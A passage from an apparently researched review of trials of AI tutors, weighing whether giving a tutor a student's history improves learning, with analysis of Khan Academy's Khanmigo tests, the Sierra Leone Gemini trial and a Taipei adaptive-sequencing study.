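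The other kind, a contextual bandit, can give different students different help. Schmucker and colleagues tested one on 1,753 questions with about 7,500 pieces of help. It used 20 features, including the student's estimated ability, response times and results in past sessions. Personalising the help beat giving every student the single best piece of help in only three cases for success on the second attempt, one for estimated ability at the end of the session, and none for completing the session. The researchers calculated these results from the logged data and didn't test personalised help in a live trial.

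Students sometimes responded differently to the same help, but personalising is worthwhile only when the best help differs between students. Suppose a paragraph raises weaker students' success rate by 40 percentage points and stronger students' by 10, and no other help does better for either group. Both groups should then get the paragraph.

Most of the features that did predict different responses to help described the current session. For 10.3% of the pieces of help, the effect on estimated ability at the end of the session depended on how far into the session the help came. For 8.0%, it depended on the student's estimated ability at that moment, and for only 0.2%, on the total number of past sessions. The two larger figures may partly reflect how the ability measure works, because help that comes late leaves fewer answers that could change the final estimate.

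A student's history may still matter for hints. Most of the questions tested recall, and Schmucker and colleagues think that responses might vary more on questions that need deeper understanding. The software could only choose from existing help, whereas a human tutor or a language model can write a new explanation for one student. The tests could also miss small gains. In the biology example, about 940 students saw each piece of help, which leaves a margin of error of about three percentage points on each success rate. A test of that size would usually miss a two-point gain from personalisation on one question, although such a gain would be worth having across thousands of questions. However, Nie and colleagues reached a similar result with 270 participants, estimating that a policy using students' pre-test scores and maths anxiety did about as well as one that ignored them.

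The CK-12 software matched questions to each student's estimated ability throughout the experiment, whichever method chose the hints. The results therefore apply to what VanLehn calls the inner loop, the help a student gets while working on a problem. They fit the expectation that such help needs little of the student's history.

### Choosing the next problem

Researchers have tested the outer loop many times, usually in small trials. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill reviewed this work in *Where's the Reward?* (2019) and found mixed results. Algorithms tended to do better when theories of learning limited what they could choose. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, started from that literature and extended the search with the help of language models, then checked the studies by hand. Their table has 31 entries, and 25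 of them use a test score as the outcome. The results look rather different when the entries are sorted by what the adaptive program had to beat:

| Comparison | Entries | Significant gain | Mixed, or only for some students or subjects | No significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems or activities in random order | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| An expert's sequence, a standard order or other rules | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
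| The school's existing lessons or practice | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The two remaining entries, both with significant gains, compared an adaptive sequence with self-directed study or with a mixture of random and human choices.

The middle row comes closest to testing what a student's history adds, because both groups practise and only the way of choosing the work differs. Its results are also the least favourable. In a 2017 trial by Doroudi and colleagues, for instance, 69 pupils in grades 4 and 5 got either problems chosen by knowledge tracing or a spiral sequence, and the results did not differ significantly. The one clear success was a 2024 trial by Clément and colleagues, with 265 second-graders, in which an adaptive program did better than an expert's sequence. A gain over a random order is less impressive, because part of it may come simply from putting the problems in a reasonable order,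 such as subtraction before long division, which any sensible teacher would do.

Chung and colleagues' main objection to comparisons with existing lessons is that several things change at once. Trials of Cognitive Tutor often included training for teachers, as did the trial of ASSISTments, a homework platform. A British trial of the Eedi maths platform, with 2,901 students, tested the whole platform rather than its choice of problems. Chung and colleagues also object to outcomes such as time taken or the share of students who finish, since neither directly measures learning. They have an interest in finding fault with earlier work, because they present their own trial as the first to avoid these weaknesses on a large scale, but the entries in their table support their criticism.

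The failures in the middle row are weak evidence too, because the five trials without a significant gain had between 69 and 212 students. If researchers compare the average scores of two groups of 50 students, the difference has to reach about 0.4 SD to count as significant. That is more than human tutoring achieves on average in the review by Nickow and colleagues. Researchers would need about 1,400 students for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 SD, or fewer if they used earlier scores to reduce the noise. Chung and colleagues report an effect of that size from their trial in Taipei, where every student had the same AI tutor and only the sequence of problems differed.

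## Trials of AI tutors that kept little or no record of the student

The Taipei trial can't show how much its AI tutor taught the students. Other researchers have compared AI tutors with written hints, human tutors or ordinary lessons. Most of the AI tutors seem to have received little information about a student beyond his current work. But few of the researchers set out to test a tutor without memory, and some hardly mention memory, so it is worth checking what each AI received before using the results to judge stateless tutors.

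### Help with a single question

Some help needs no information about the student. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) compared ChatGPT's hints with human tutors' hints and with no help, using 274 participants and problems from four areas of maths. Participants who got ChatGPT's hints gained 17%, while those without help gained 1.85%. ChatGPT's hints did better than the human ones in all four areas, but the differences were not statistically significant. Pardos and Bhandari describe help based on a student's skills and earlier answers as a future possibility, so these hints appear to have depended only on the problem, which is question-only access.

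*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial that came closer to ordinary tutoring. Over seven weeks, 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools used the Eedi maths platform. Eedi's questions are multiple choice, and each wrong option corresponds to a common misconception.

When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave some help and then showed the same question again. The trial randomly assigned 91 students to get a short, pre-written hint about their misconception and the other 74 to chat with a tutor. Each chat session was then randomly assigned to one of two formats: either a human tutor wrote the messages alone, or LearnLM, a Google model with extra training for teaching, drafted each message and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it.

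LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception, and the student's first name and year group. It also received a predicted score for the current quiz. Its instructions called for brief, simple language if the prediction was below 50%, and help with more advanced concepts if it was 80% or more. The platform presumably based the prediction on a record of the student's earlier answers, so LearnLM wasn't quite a stateless tutor, though it received nothing about past tutoring sessions.

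The researchers measured three outcomes, adjusting each for how well students had done before the trial:

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

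The first two outcomes are weak evidence of learning. A student who rules out his first answer and guesses again has a one-in-three chance of being right, and he has just discussed the same question with a tutor. The next unit is a better test because it covers a new topic and the student answers before getting any help with it. Students who had made no mistake in the previous unit got 69.0% of these questions right, so those who had worked with LearnLM did almost as well.

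LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors is uncertain. The estimated probability is 95% that the true difference lies between −1.4 and 12.4 points, and 93.6% that LearnLM is better. The comparison used 328 sessions with LearnLM and 376 with human tutors, but these came from at most 74 students. The advantage over written hints is clearer, at 10.1 points with a range of 4.6 to 15.4. However, the researchers counted a cancelled tutoring session as a hint, which weakens this comparison because some students in effect chose the hint.

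The 66.2% is a result for LearnLM and a supervising teacher together. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts without changes and later found only five factual errors among them. Of their edits, 44.3% were about pace, often to let a student move on after getting the right answer. The tutors said LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had lost patience, so some students might have given up without a supervisor.

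The supervisors could also remember students. One said she liked to greet a student she had already helped twice, which LearnLM couldn't do. Because human tutors who might remember the student took part in both kinds of chat, the trial did not compare tutoring with memory to tutoring without it.

### The tutor's instructions

An AI tutor can have detailed information about a lesson without knowing anything about the student. Kestin, Miller and colleagues built a tutor called PS2 Pal for Physical Sciences 2, a Harvard course. The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that they built it on OpenAI's GPT models and refined detailed prompts in advance. According to The Hechinger Report, they told it to write no more than a few sentences at a time and to reveal only one step at a time. It also had to encourage students to try a problem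 before it revealed the answer.

The experiment covered two lessons, one on surface tension and one on fluid flow. Each student learned one topic in class and the other with the AI tutor in a dorm room, in random order. A press account quoted by Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, reports that students learned "a lot more" with the tutor in both lessons. The class was a demanding comparison because students worked on problems together with feedback from the lecturer before receiving direct explanations. Miller told the Harvard Gazette that the course was already "very, very well taught".

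These accounts describe PS2 Pal's instructions but don't mention any record of students' earlier work. It probably had access to the current conversation, since it needed that to reveal one step at a time. A longer memory would have been of little use in the experiment, which lasted only two lessons, and the researchers saw the tutor's advantage as giving students their first substantial introduction to difficult material. Bloom's students were in much the same situation when they taught children probability and cartography. One Harvard group studied alone in a dorm room and the other with classmates, so the result reflects the whole arrangement, not just who taught them.

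Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that an AI tutor's instructions can determine whether it helps or harms learning. They tested two versions of a tutor based on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, in maths classes at Turkish high schools. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a paper on training primary-school maths teachers, summarises the result. Students with unrestricted access did better during practice but worse afterwards, when they had to work without the AI. The version with guardrails meant to protect learning largely avoided this harm.

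The summary doesn't include what information either version had about the students, but the harm probably arose because students let the unrestricted tutor think for them, which doesn't involve memory. A tutor can withhold answers in its first conversation with a student, without any record of him. The guarded tutor avoided harm, but the summary gives no evidence that it left students better at maths than ordinary practice would have.

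A platform that counted those practice answers as unaided work would have raised its estimate of the students' mastery while their ability to work alone was falling.

### Nine weeks of maths lessons in Sierra Leone

The largest of these trials followed whole classes for most of a school term, with 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8 at 12 schools in Sierra Leone (*Teaching with Gemini*, LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026). Within each school and grade, a lottery assigned half the maths classrooms to Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini app. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the tool guides students with questions and step-by-step help instead of giving direct answers.

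Teachers used the app in two of the four weekly maths periods for eight weeks, within a nine-week window that allowed for late starts. The app replaced ordinary teaching time, while the other classrooms kept their usual lessons. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classrooms had used Gemini. Half the questions covered topics taught during the trial, and the rest covered the wider curriculum and earlier grades.

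Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 SD higher than the others, after adjustment for starting scores. This intent-to-treat effect is close to the average of 0.288 SD that Nickow and colleagues found for human tutoring, although the students and tests were very different. *Teaching with Gemini* also cites a World Bank study of generative AI in Nigeria, by De Simone and colleagues (2025), as evidence that well-designed AI tools can help students.

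Google made the app and led the research, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced the result in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026). The registered plan and the outside tests help protect against a flattering result. The estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488 SD. Without the adjustment for starting scores, the effect was 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. The adjustment seems fair because the Gemini classrooms happened to start slightly behind, but the result is less secure because its statistical significance depends on it.

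*Teaching with Gemini* equates the gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of extra progress in low- and middle-income countries. This conversion implies that students there typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a whole year, which is why the figure is so large for a nine-week trial. The paper also estimates an effect of 0.380 SD for students who completed the requested 12 hours, as 69% did. That estimate is probably too high, because it attributes the entire gain to those students, and a student who stopped at 11 hours presumably learned something too.

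Students who started with higher maths scores gained more, with the effect growing by 0.195 SD for each additional SD in starting score. This implies a gain of about 0.445 SD for a student one SD above the average and about 0.055 SD for a student one SD below it. The estimated effect was −0.078 SD in grade 7, compared with about 0.35 SD in grade 8. The grade 7 estimate is uncertain because only 16 of the 48 classrooms were in that grade, but the average effect may not apply to a school's youngest or weakest students.

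This pattern is the opposite of the one De Barros and Ganimian found with Mindspark, where matching the content to the student's level helped those who started furthest behind. In Sierra Leone, teachers prepared prompts for a whole class. A tutor with some information about each student's level might have sent the weaker ones back to easier work. This is a plausible argument for a learner record, but the trial didn't test it. The researchers suspect that low motivation, weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers held weaker students back. Their results give little support to the reading explanation, since the effect hardly varied with students' initial reading scores.

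Gemini's access to the students' history is less clear than in the UK trial. Students sometimes continued an old chat on another day, which gave the app the earlier conversation. The description of the student accounts doesn't mention whether any longer-term memory was on. Any such memory would have been of doubtful use, because two students normally shared each device and different pairs used it in different lessons, so what the app carried over could easily have been about somebody else. The trial most closely matches same-session access, with some sessions stretched over several days.

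### Who kept track of the students

In the UK, Harvard and Sierra Leone trials, the AI didn't have to plan a course. Eedi arranged its units in sequences of five, each building on the one before, and called in a tutor only when a student made a mistake. At Harvard, the researchers wrote the prompts for each lesson, and the course determined the topics. In VanLehn's terms, the AI ran the inner loop while people or ordinary code ran the outer one.

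The teachers in Sierra Leone did the most. They set the objectives of each lesson, checked what students already knew, wrote the first prompt for them to type and led a class discussion at the end. While pairs worked with Gemini, the teacher walked round helping those who were stuck. In focus groups, nine teachers described pairing stronger students with weaker ones, and some changed the pairs according to quiz results. They were organising lessons using knowledge of the students, including recent scores, that Gemini probably lacked.

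Teachers also passed some of this information to Gemini by hand. In training, they learned how to put the students' grade and country into a prompt so that the replies would suit the class, and one teacher had students type their level as soon as they got the tablet. These details give a tutor without memory a useful starting point, but someone has to supply them every time. *Teaching with Gemini* treats the teachers' work as no less essential to the gains than the app.

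Eedi's platform kept track of students differently. Besides tutoring, it offers personalised review of older material and practice on the skills a new topic requires, and it shows teachers which misconceptions each student has. These features need stored answers, but LearnLM saw almost none of those answers.

The table below sets out the access and results for each trial.

| Tutor | Students | What the AI received about the student | Compared with | Result |
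|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's hints | 274 participants | Apparently nothing (question only) | No help | Gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% |
| PS2 Pal | Harvard physics students, over two lessons | Probably the current conversation (same session) | A class with active learning | Larger gains on both topics |
| Two GPT-4 tutors | Turkish high-school students | Unclear | Work without the AI | Unrestricted version lowered later unaided scores; guarded version largely avoided this |
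| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 165 students, over seven weeks | The conversation, year group and a predicted score (same session, plus a little of a read-only record) | Human tutors and written hints | 66.2% right on the next topic's first question, compared with 60.7% and 56.2% |
| Gemini Guided Learning | 1,763 students, over nine weeks | The conversation, sometimes continued for days; any longer memory unstated | Ordinary maths lessons | 0.258 SD higher scores |

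### What the gains imply about memory

These results are good evidence that students can learn a substantial amount from an AI tutor with little or no long-term memory, at least when someone else chooses the work. This conclusion doesn't depend on any single trial, because the gains appear with university students and 13-year-olds, in single sessions and over a term, and against comparisons ranging from a written hint to a well-run Harvard class. The Sierra Leone trial is the weakest evidence because the tutor's longer memory might have been on. But students there shared devices and worked in changing pairs, so memory is unlikely to explain the gain.

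None of these trials compared the same tutor with and without memory, so they can't show whether memory adds anything. The Sierra Leone trial found a gain of 0.258 SD, and it would have found the same gain even if a tutor with a full learner record could have raised scores in those classrooms by more, say, 0.358 SD. Comparing one trial with another doesn't isolate the effect of memory either, because the tutors, students, tests and teachers also differ.

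The trials were also too short to show much benefit from memory. A tutor with memory can schedule reviews and notice that a student has been stuck for weeks, but these abilities hardly matter over two physics lessons. The UK trial lasted seven weeks, but its test of learning counted only students who went on to the next unit the same day. The trial also reassigned students at random for every session, so they moved back and forth between LearnLM and human tutors, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the cumulative effect of either.

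Immediate tests also come before students have had time to forget. Students whose tutor explains well but never returns to a topic could score as well that day as students whose tutor schedules reviews, but much worse two months later. The final test in Sierra Leone was a better measure of retention because it covered weeks of work and some older material. But that trial lasted nine weeks, so the app's novelty may have inflated the results. Teachers there described students rushing to class to use it, and nobody knows how long such excitement lasts. A trial of Khanmigo in Tennessee ran for two years, long enough for the novelty to fade.

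The strongest reason for caution is that students in these trials used the tutors with a lot of structure around them. A school whose teachers plan the lessons and follow each student's progress has fairly good reason to expect a stateless tutor to be useful. There is much less evidence that one would help a student working at home with no assigned work. He would have to decide what to study, remember what he got wrong last week and notice when he needed to go back a step. Students in the trials weren't asked to do that, and weaker students would probably find it hardest.

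In a direct test, all students would have the same tutor and lessons, but the tutor would see earlier work for only half of them. The effect of memory might well be small. If it were 0.05 SD, about a fifth of the gain in Sierra Leone, researchers would need roughly 12,500 students for an 80% chance of detecting it, on the same assumptions that gave 1,400 for an effect of 0.15 SD. They would need more if they assigned whole classrooms, and fewer if they adjusted for earlier scores. Few school trials are close to that size, but an online platform with many students can run one.

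## Khan Academy's tests of giving the tutor a student's history

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy ran live tests that gave Khanmigo a student's earlier work in some conversations and not in others. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) report the results with margins of error in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*. Khan Academy's blog post *How Khan Academy Is Building a Better AI Tutor* (2026) summarises the results but makes one of them look more certain than the paper does.

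The tests ran while students worked on exercises, which usually have four or seven questions on one skill. Khanmigo normally received the question, the student's progress on it and the conversation so far. It didn't receive the platform's record of the student's earlier work, so it was close to a stateless tutor. Each test added part of that record to the model's input text, but the model couldn't change the record.

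### Assignment by conversation

School trials usually assign students or classes to a tutor, but most of Khan Academy's tests randomly assigned individual conversations, or "threads". If Tom asked for help with multiplication on Monday and again on Tuesday, Khanmigo might receive his history on Monday but not on Tuesday. GrowthBook's *What I Learned from Khan Academy About A/B Testing AI*, an article from the company whose software ran the tests, explains that Khan Academy built extra infrastructure for this because it judges tutoring quality one conversation at a time. Assigning conversations also gives more data points than assigning students, so a test needs only a week or two.

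The main outcome was next-item correctness, the share of students who solve the next problem on the same skill unaided after being tutored. Suppose Khanmigo helps Tom with 47 × 36, and he then tries 58 × 24 in the same exercise and the same sitting. His answer counts if he works it out without Khanmigo. If he asks for more help or stops for the day, the calculation excludes him.

Khan Academy also rated students' cognitive engagement, using a second language model to classify whether their messages showed thinking or just asked for the answer. "Is it 1,410 because the 3 means 30?" would count as engaged, and "just tell me" would not. Compared with human experts, the model missed 17% of the engaged messages and wrongly counted 8% of the others as engaged, and the researchers corrected their estimates for such errors. According to GrowthBook, Khan Academy's earlier research found that more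 engaged students bring more skills up to proficiency, though that might be partly because keen students do both.

### What the percentages mean

Udeshi and colleagues write that next-item correctness "increased by" a percentage, which could be an absolute or a relative gain. If 60% of students solved the next problem before a change, an increase of 3.37% could raise the share to 63.4% (adding 3.37 percentage points) or to 62.0% (adding 3.37% of 60%).

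The figures are almost certainly relative. GrowthBook's *Statistical Details* describes relative gains as the software's default, and the paper also gives changes in response time and reading level as percentages, which only make sense as relative changes. Khan Academy doesn't publish the starting share, so the 60% here is only an illustration.

The Khan Academy post advertises a "six-percentage-point improvement", probably by adding two gains of 3.4% and 2.7%. From a starting share of 60%, relative gains of that size would be worth about 2.0 and 1.6 percentage points, or 3.7 when added before rounding. Adding them also assumes that a tutor with both kinds of information gets the full benefit of each, and neither account reports a test of the combination.

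### What each kind of history changed

The table gives the main results, with the change of model in the last row for comparison. The figures after "±" are margins for a 95% interval.

| What changed | Next-item correctness | Other reported changes |
|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo saw recent attempts | +3.37% ± 3.79 | Turns per conversation +2.49% ± 2.69 |
| Khanmigo saw mastery of prerequisites and had instructions to review them | +2.74% ± 2.46 | None |
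| Khanmigo saw the mastery level for the current skill | No significant change reported | Answers given away −55.16% ± 7.42; reading level −5.59% ± 1.57; turns +2.83% ± 1.73 |
| Khanmigo saw the conversation log for the session | No measurable improvement | None |
| Khanmigo saw 24 hours of logs in plain text | None reported | Cognitive engagement +5.09% |
| The maths checker used a newer model | +3.41% ± 3.41 | Cognitive engagement +19.29% ± 12.09; turns −3.54% ± 1.80 |

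In the test of recent attempts, Khanmigo received a list of the questions in the exercise that the student had tried in the last hour, with when he tried them and whether he got them right. For older attempts, it received only the total numbers of right and wrong answers. Its only instruction was to tailor its tutoring to this information. From a starting share of 60% correct, the gain of 3.37% would be about one extra correct answer in every 50, but the interval runs from −0.42% to 7.16%, so the true effect could be zero.

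In the prerequisite test, Khan Academy gave Khanmigo the student's mastery level for each prerequisite skill. It told Khanmigo to suggest reviewing any skill the student had practised but was not yet proficient in, and to provide a worked example. Udeshi and colleagues illustrate this with a student who is stuck on two-digit multiplication, as Tom was. The ordinary Khanmigo asks him to work out 30 × 40. The version with the mastery data suggests reviewing partial products, works through 23 × 14 to get 322, and then invites him to try the original question.

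This gain is the more secure of the two, since its interval runs from 0.28% to 5.20%. But the change combined information about the student with a new way of teaching. A worked example might help almost anyone who writes "help, I don't know how to do this", and a stateless tutor could offer one to everybody. To isolate the value of the record, Khan Academy would have to give worked examples in both versions and let only one version use the student's record to choose the topic.

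In another test, Khan Academy gave Khanmigo only the student's mastery level for the current skill. The five levels run from "unfamiliar" to "mastered". A student who scores below 70% on an exercise is at the "attempted" level, one who scores at least 70% is "familiar", and one with a perfect score is "proficient". The prompt included an explanation of the levels and the instruction "Please tailor your tutoring style."

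With the student's history, the tutor gave away the answer before the student's own attempt about half as often. Its language was also slightly simpler, with a 5.59% fall in reading level, which would take a reply from grade 6.0 to about 5.7. The paper lists no significant change in next-item correctness. The true effect could still be positive, because a test with a margin of error of three or four percent would easily miss a gain of one percent.

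The drop in answers Khanmigo gave away is also weak evidence that it used the mastery level. Moving the main tutor from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, cut the number of answers given away by 96.66% without any new information about the student. Udeshi and colleagues report no significant gain in next-item correctness from that change either, so withholding answers doesn't seem to be enough to help students get the next question right. Part of any such drop also disappears soon, as students find new ways to coax answers out of the tutor.

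The conversation logs came closest to a memory of past tutoring. Khan Academy first gave the tutor the full log of the current session in JSON, a data-exchange format. Student performance didn't measurably improve. The developers then switched the log to plain text and included every conversation about the same skill from the previous 24 hours. Cognitive engagement rose by 5.09%. Khan Academy puts the chance of a real improvement at 99.4%, which implies a margin of error of about ±4.

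The format and the time span changed together, so the result can't show which of them mattered. If the format did, the lesson is mostly about how to write a prompt. Khan Academy names next-item correctness as the primary outcome for its tests of student history, but it reports only engagement for the revised logs. Students who reason more in the chat may well learn more, but this test doesn't establish that.

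### The blog's 97.5% and the paper's interval

Khan Academy writes that there is a 97.5% chance that including recent attempts is better than leaving them out, but the paper's interval for the same change includes zero. Most of this apparent conflict comes from describing the same uncertainty in two ways.

The 97.5% is what the testing software calls a "chance to win". GrowthBook calculates it by drawing a bell curve around the estimated gain and finding how much of the curve lies above zero. A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors wide on each side, so the calculation is

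$$\text{chance to win} = \Phi\left(\frac{1.96 \times \text{estimate}}{\text{margin}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. For recent attempts, 1.96 × 3.37 / 3.79 is 1.74, which gives a chance of about 96%. For prerequisites the result is 98.5%, exactly as in the blog.

Khan Academy adopts a change when its chance to win exceeds 95% and nothing else gets worse. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the curve at each end, so it includes zero whenever the chance to win is below 97.5%. A change with a 96% chance can therefore pass the rule even though its interval includes zero. This is reasonable for a free product improvement, because the change is more likely to help than to harm, but researchers usually apply a higher standard before they call an effect significant.

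The remaining gap between 96% and 97.5% is too small to affect the conclusion, and neither account explains it. A chance of 97.5% would put the bottom of the interval at zero instead of −0.42%. The two accounts may have used data from different days. Or somebody may have confused this test with that of the newer maths checker, where the gain of 3.41% ± 3.41 also rounds to 3.4% and gives a chance of exactly 97.5%.

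A bigger problem is that both figures probably overstate how certain the results are. GrowthBook's default setting ignores how large such effects usually are, and Udeshi and colleagues write that most of their experiments produced small gains. If the true effects of changes like these average zero, with an SD of 2%, the best estimate for including recent attempts falls from 3.37% to about 1.7%, and the chance that including them helps falls to about 89%. Under the same assumption, the chance that including prerequisites helps is about 97%.

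Khan Academy also ran more than 40 tests in the five months before the paper. A useless change has a one-in-20 chance of passing a 95% threshold on any one measure, so 40 useless changes would produce about two false successes. GrowthBook offers corrections for this problem, but not for analyses that report a "chance to win". Many of the changes probably had some effect, so two is not an estimate of how many results are false. But when developers pick out the successful tests, the gains they report tend to be too large.

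The blog's thread counts also make the results look more precise than they are. It cites 608,000 threads for recent attempts and 1.36 million for prerequisites. If all 608,000 had led to an unaided next answer, with an even split between the versions and 60% of answers correct, the margin would have been about ±0.4%. The actual margin was ±3.79%, which implies roughly 7,000 such answers, and the margin for prerequisites implies roughly 17,000. An uneven split could explain part of the gap, but more likely only a small fraction of threads ended with the student trying another question alone. Khan Academy separately counts the threads with at least one turn, so some threads apparently contain no conversation.

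### A newer model did about as well

Khanmigo uses a separate maths checker to check the student's working before the tutor replies. When Khan Academy moved the checker from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, next-item correctness rose by 3.41% ± 3.41. The gain from showing the tutor recent attempts was almost the same, but the comparison is very rough because the difference between the two gains has a margin of error of about five percent either way.

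The comparison still suggests that a school that refuses to let the AI see its students' attempts might give up about as much, on this measure, as it would by staying one model behind in a supporting component. Models will improve anyway, but sharing a record will still reduce students' privacy. However, a school can both share the history and upgrade the model, and a better model might also make better use of the history.

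Udeshi and colleagues attribute a 10% rise in next-item correctness to all their experiments combined. The gains from recent attempts, prerequisites and the newer maths checker compound to 9.8%, so they may have calculated the total from separate estimates instead of measuring it. If so, the total is too high for the same reasons the estimates are.

### What the outcome misses

Next-item correctness counts only students who try another question on their own, so it can rise without any extra learning. Suppose that 100 students would normally try the next question and 60 would get it right. If the tutor sends three of the weakest to review an earlier skill and they don't come back that day, 60 of the remaining 97 get it right, which raises the share to 61.9%, a relative gain of 3.1%. This is a particular worry for the prerequisite test, in which Khanmigo had instructions to suggest such reviews.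 Khan Academy doesn't report whether the same share of students reached the next question in both versions.

Khan Academy's primary metrics improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas. Udeshi and colleagues attribute this to more motivated students using the platform, since its use is optional during the holidays. The mix of students can therefore affect the metrics, though this can't by itself distort a comparison between two versions running at the same time.

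Randomly assigning a version to each conversation, rather than to each student, could hide a real benefit. If seeing Tom's history helps Khanmigo teach him something on Monday, he still knows it on Tuesday, when he may be assigned the version without history. His correct answer then counts in favour of that version. The tests also can't show whether the benefit grows over a term, because no student stayed with one version.

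Most of the information was also very recent. The detailed list of attempts covered one hour, and the conversation logs covered one day. A tutor that could see the whole current session would have had much of this information without any long-term record. Mastery levels can reflect much older work, but neither they nor the totals of earlier right and wrong answers include dates, so Khanmigo couldn't have used them to schedule reviews or notice weeks of failure. Even if it could have, a test that ends with the next problem wouldn't have measured the benefit.

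All eight researchers on the paper work for Khan Academy, which built the product and chose which of its tests to describe. To its credit, it published several failures, and the paper includes the margin of error that makes its main result look doubtful. Khan Academy has still acted on the results. Its *Learning in the Open* reports that the redesigned Khanmigo, which it was piloting in spring 2026, receives information about mastery and prerequisites.

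Khan Academy has a better measure for testing whether that was wise. In an interview with Weiss (2026) in *Kristen's Corner Winter 2026*, its chief learning officer, Kristen DiCerbo, describes next-question success as the most fine-grained of the organisation's signals. Khan Academy also tracks a broader measure, how many students bring at least two skills a week up to proficiency, a pace it associates with higher scores on outside tests. To find out whether giving the tutor students' history helps more of them reach that pace, Khan Academy would have to assign students, rather than individual conversations, to groups and keep them there for months. *One Click Away*, the two-year Tennessee trial, assigned students and measured their maths achievement, but it tested access to Khan Academy with Khanmigo as a whole.

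## The Taipei trial of choosing the next problem from a student's history

Khan Academy gave a student's history to the chatbot and measured the next answer. Chung and colleagues instead used the history in a program that chooses practice problems, and measured students' scores on an exam at the end of a five-month course. The students were learning Python programming at ten high schools in Taipei. They all watched the same recorded lectures and could ask the same chatbot for help. Half of them, chosen at random, got a fixed sequence of problems that went from easy to hard in each module. An algorithm picked problems one at a time for the other half.

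The chatbot was close to a stateless tutor in both groups. It ran on GPT-4o, and with each question it received the current problem, details such as its difficulty, and a sample solution. Chung and colleagues do not list any information about the student's earlier work among its inputs. It was instructed not to give direct answers. The platform logged every code edit, submission and chat message for both groups, but a student's record affected which problem came next only in the adaptive group.

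### How the algorithm estimates what a student knows

Basic knowledge tracing relies on whether answers are right or wrong, which is of little use in a programming course. A student's first attempt usually fails, often because of a small syntax error, so almost nobody would ever appear to master anything if first attempts were used. Using final attempts would make everyone appear to have mastered everything, because the platform didn't let students move on until their program worked.

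Chung and colleagues counted attempts instead. They describe a student's knowledge by her expected effort, $E$, which is roughly the number of serious attempts she would need on a standard problem. A lower number is better. Three numbers determine how her effort changes during a module:

- $c_2$ is the effort she would still need after a lot of practice;
- $c_1$ is how far above that level she starts, so that $E$ begins at $c_1 + c_2$;
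- $\tau$ is her learning speed.

Each problem has a difficulty $a$, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. After she solves it, her expected effort becomes

$$E_{\text{next}} = c_2 + (E - c_2)\,e^{-\tau(1.2 + a)}$$

The researchers designed this equation by hand to match patterns in a pilot with 52 students in 2024. It assumes that harder problems teach more. It also counts problems without tracking the days that pass, so, like basic knowledge tracing, it doesn't account for forgetting.

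A language model supplies the evidence by reading a student's successive submissions and counting only those that change the logic, approach or function of the code. In one example, a student only added spaces to a loop, so the submission did not count. In another, a student checking internet addresses added tests that each address had four parts, all between 0 and 255, which counted as a serious attempt. This filtering seems worthwhile, since serious attempts explained 14% of the variation in students' results and unfiltered attempts only 8%.

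A language model also rates each chat from 1 to 10. Asking about the difference between two Python commands earns a higher score than "Please tell me the answer." According to the paper's main text, these ratings are used to update the estimate after each problem, but in the equations only the attempts do that. The ratings help set the starting estimate for a module.

That starting estimate comes from a separate model that predicts whether the student will be a fast or slow learner in the module. (The researchers call it a random forest in the main text and a gradient-boosted model in the supplement. Both combine many decision trees.) The model uses a survey from the beginning of the course and, when available, the student's solving times, attempts and chats from earlier modules. The researchers trained it on pilot data for the first three modules and on data from earlier in the trial after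 that.

### Updating the estimate and looking ahead

The algorithm keeps a list of candidates, called particles, rather than a single estimate of the three numbers. Each candidate has a probability and its own $c_1$, $c_2$ and $\tau$, taken from a curve fitted to an earlier student's work. If the prediction model gives a student a 70% chance of being a fast learner, the fast candidates together start with 70% of the probability. After each problem, a particle filter moves probability towards the candidates that best predicted how many attempts she made.

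A candidate predicts an average of $\lambda = 0.9\,(1 + a)\,E_{\text{next}}$ attempts. The chance of seeing exactly $k$ attempts then follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts:

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

This example of one update uses invented numbers and two candidates instead of the real system's many. Suppose a student, Mei, is equally likely to be a fast or slow learner when she begins a module. Both candidates have $c_1 = 3$ and $c_2 = 1$, so her expected effort starts at 4. She gets an easy problem and solves it in one serious attempt.

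| | Fast candidate | Slow candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning speed, $\tau$ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability before the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Expected effort after the problem | 2.65 | 3.66 |
| Average number of attempts predicted | 2.38 | 3.29 |
| Chance of exactly one attempt | 0.220 | 0.122 |
| Probability after the problem | 64% | 36% |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule. Dividing 0.220 by the sum of 0.220 and 0.122 gives 0.64. If Mei had needed six attempts, the probability that she is a fast learner would have dropped to 0.26.

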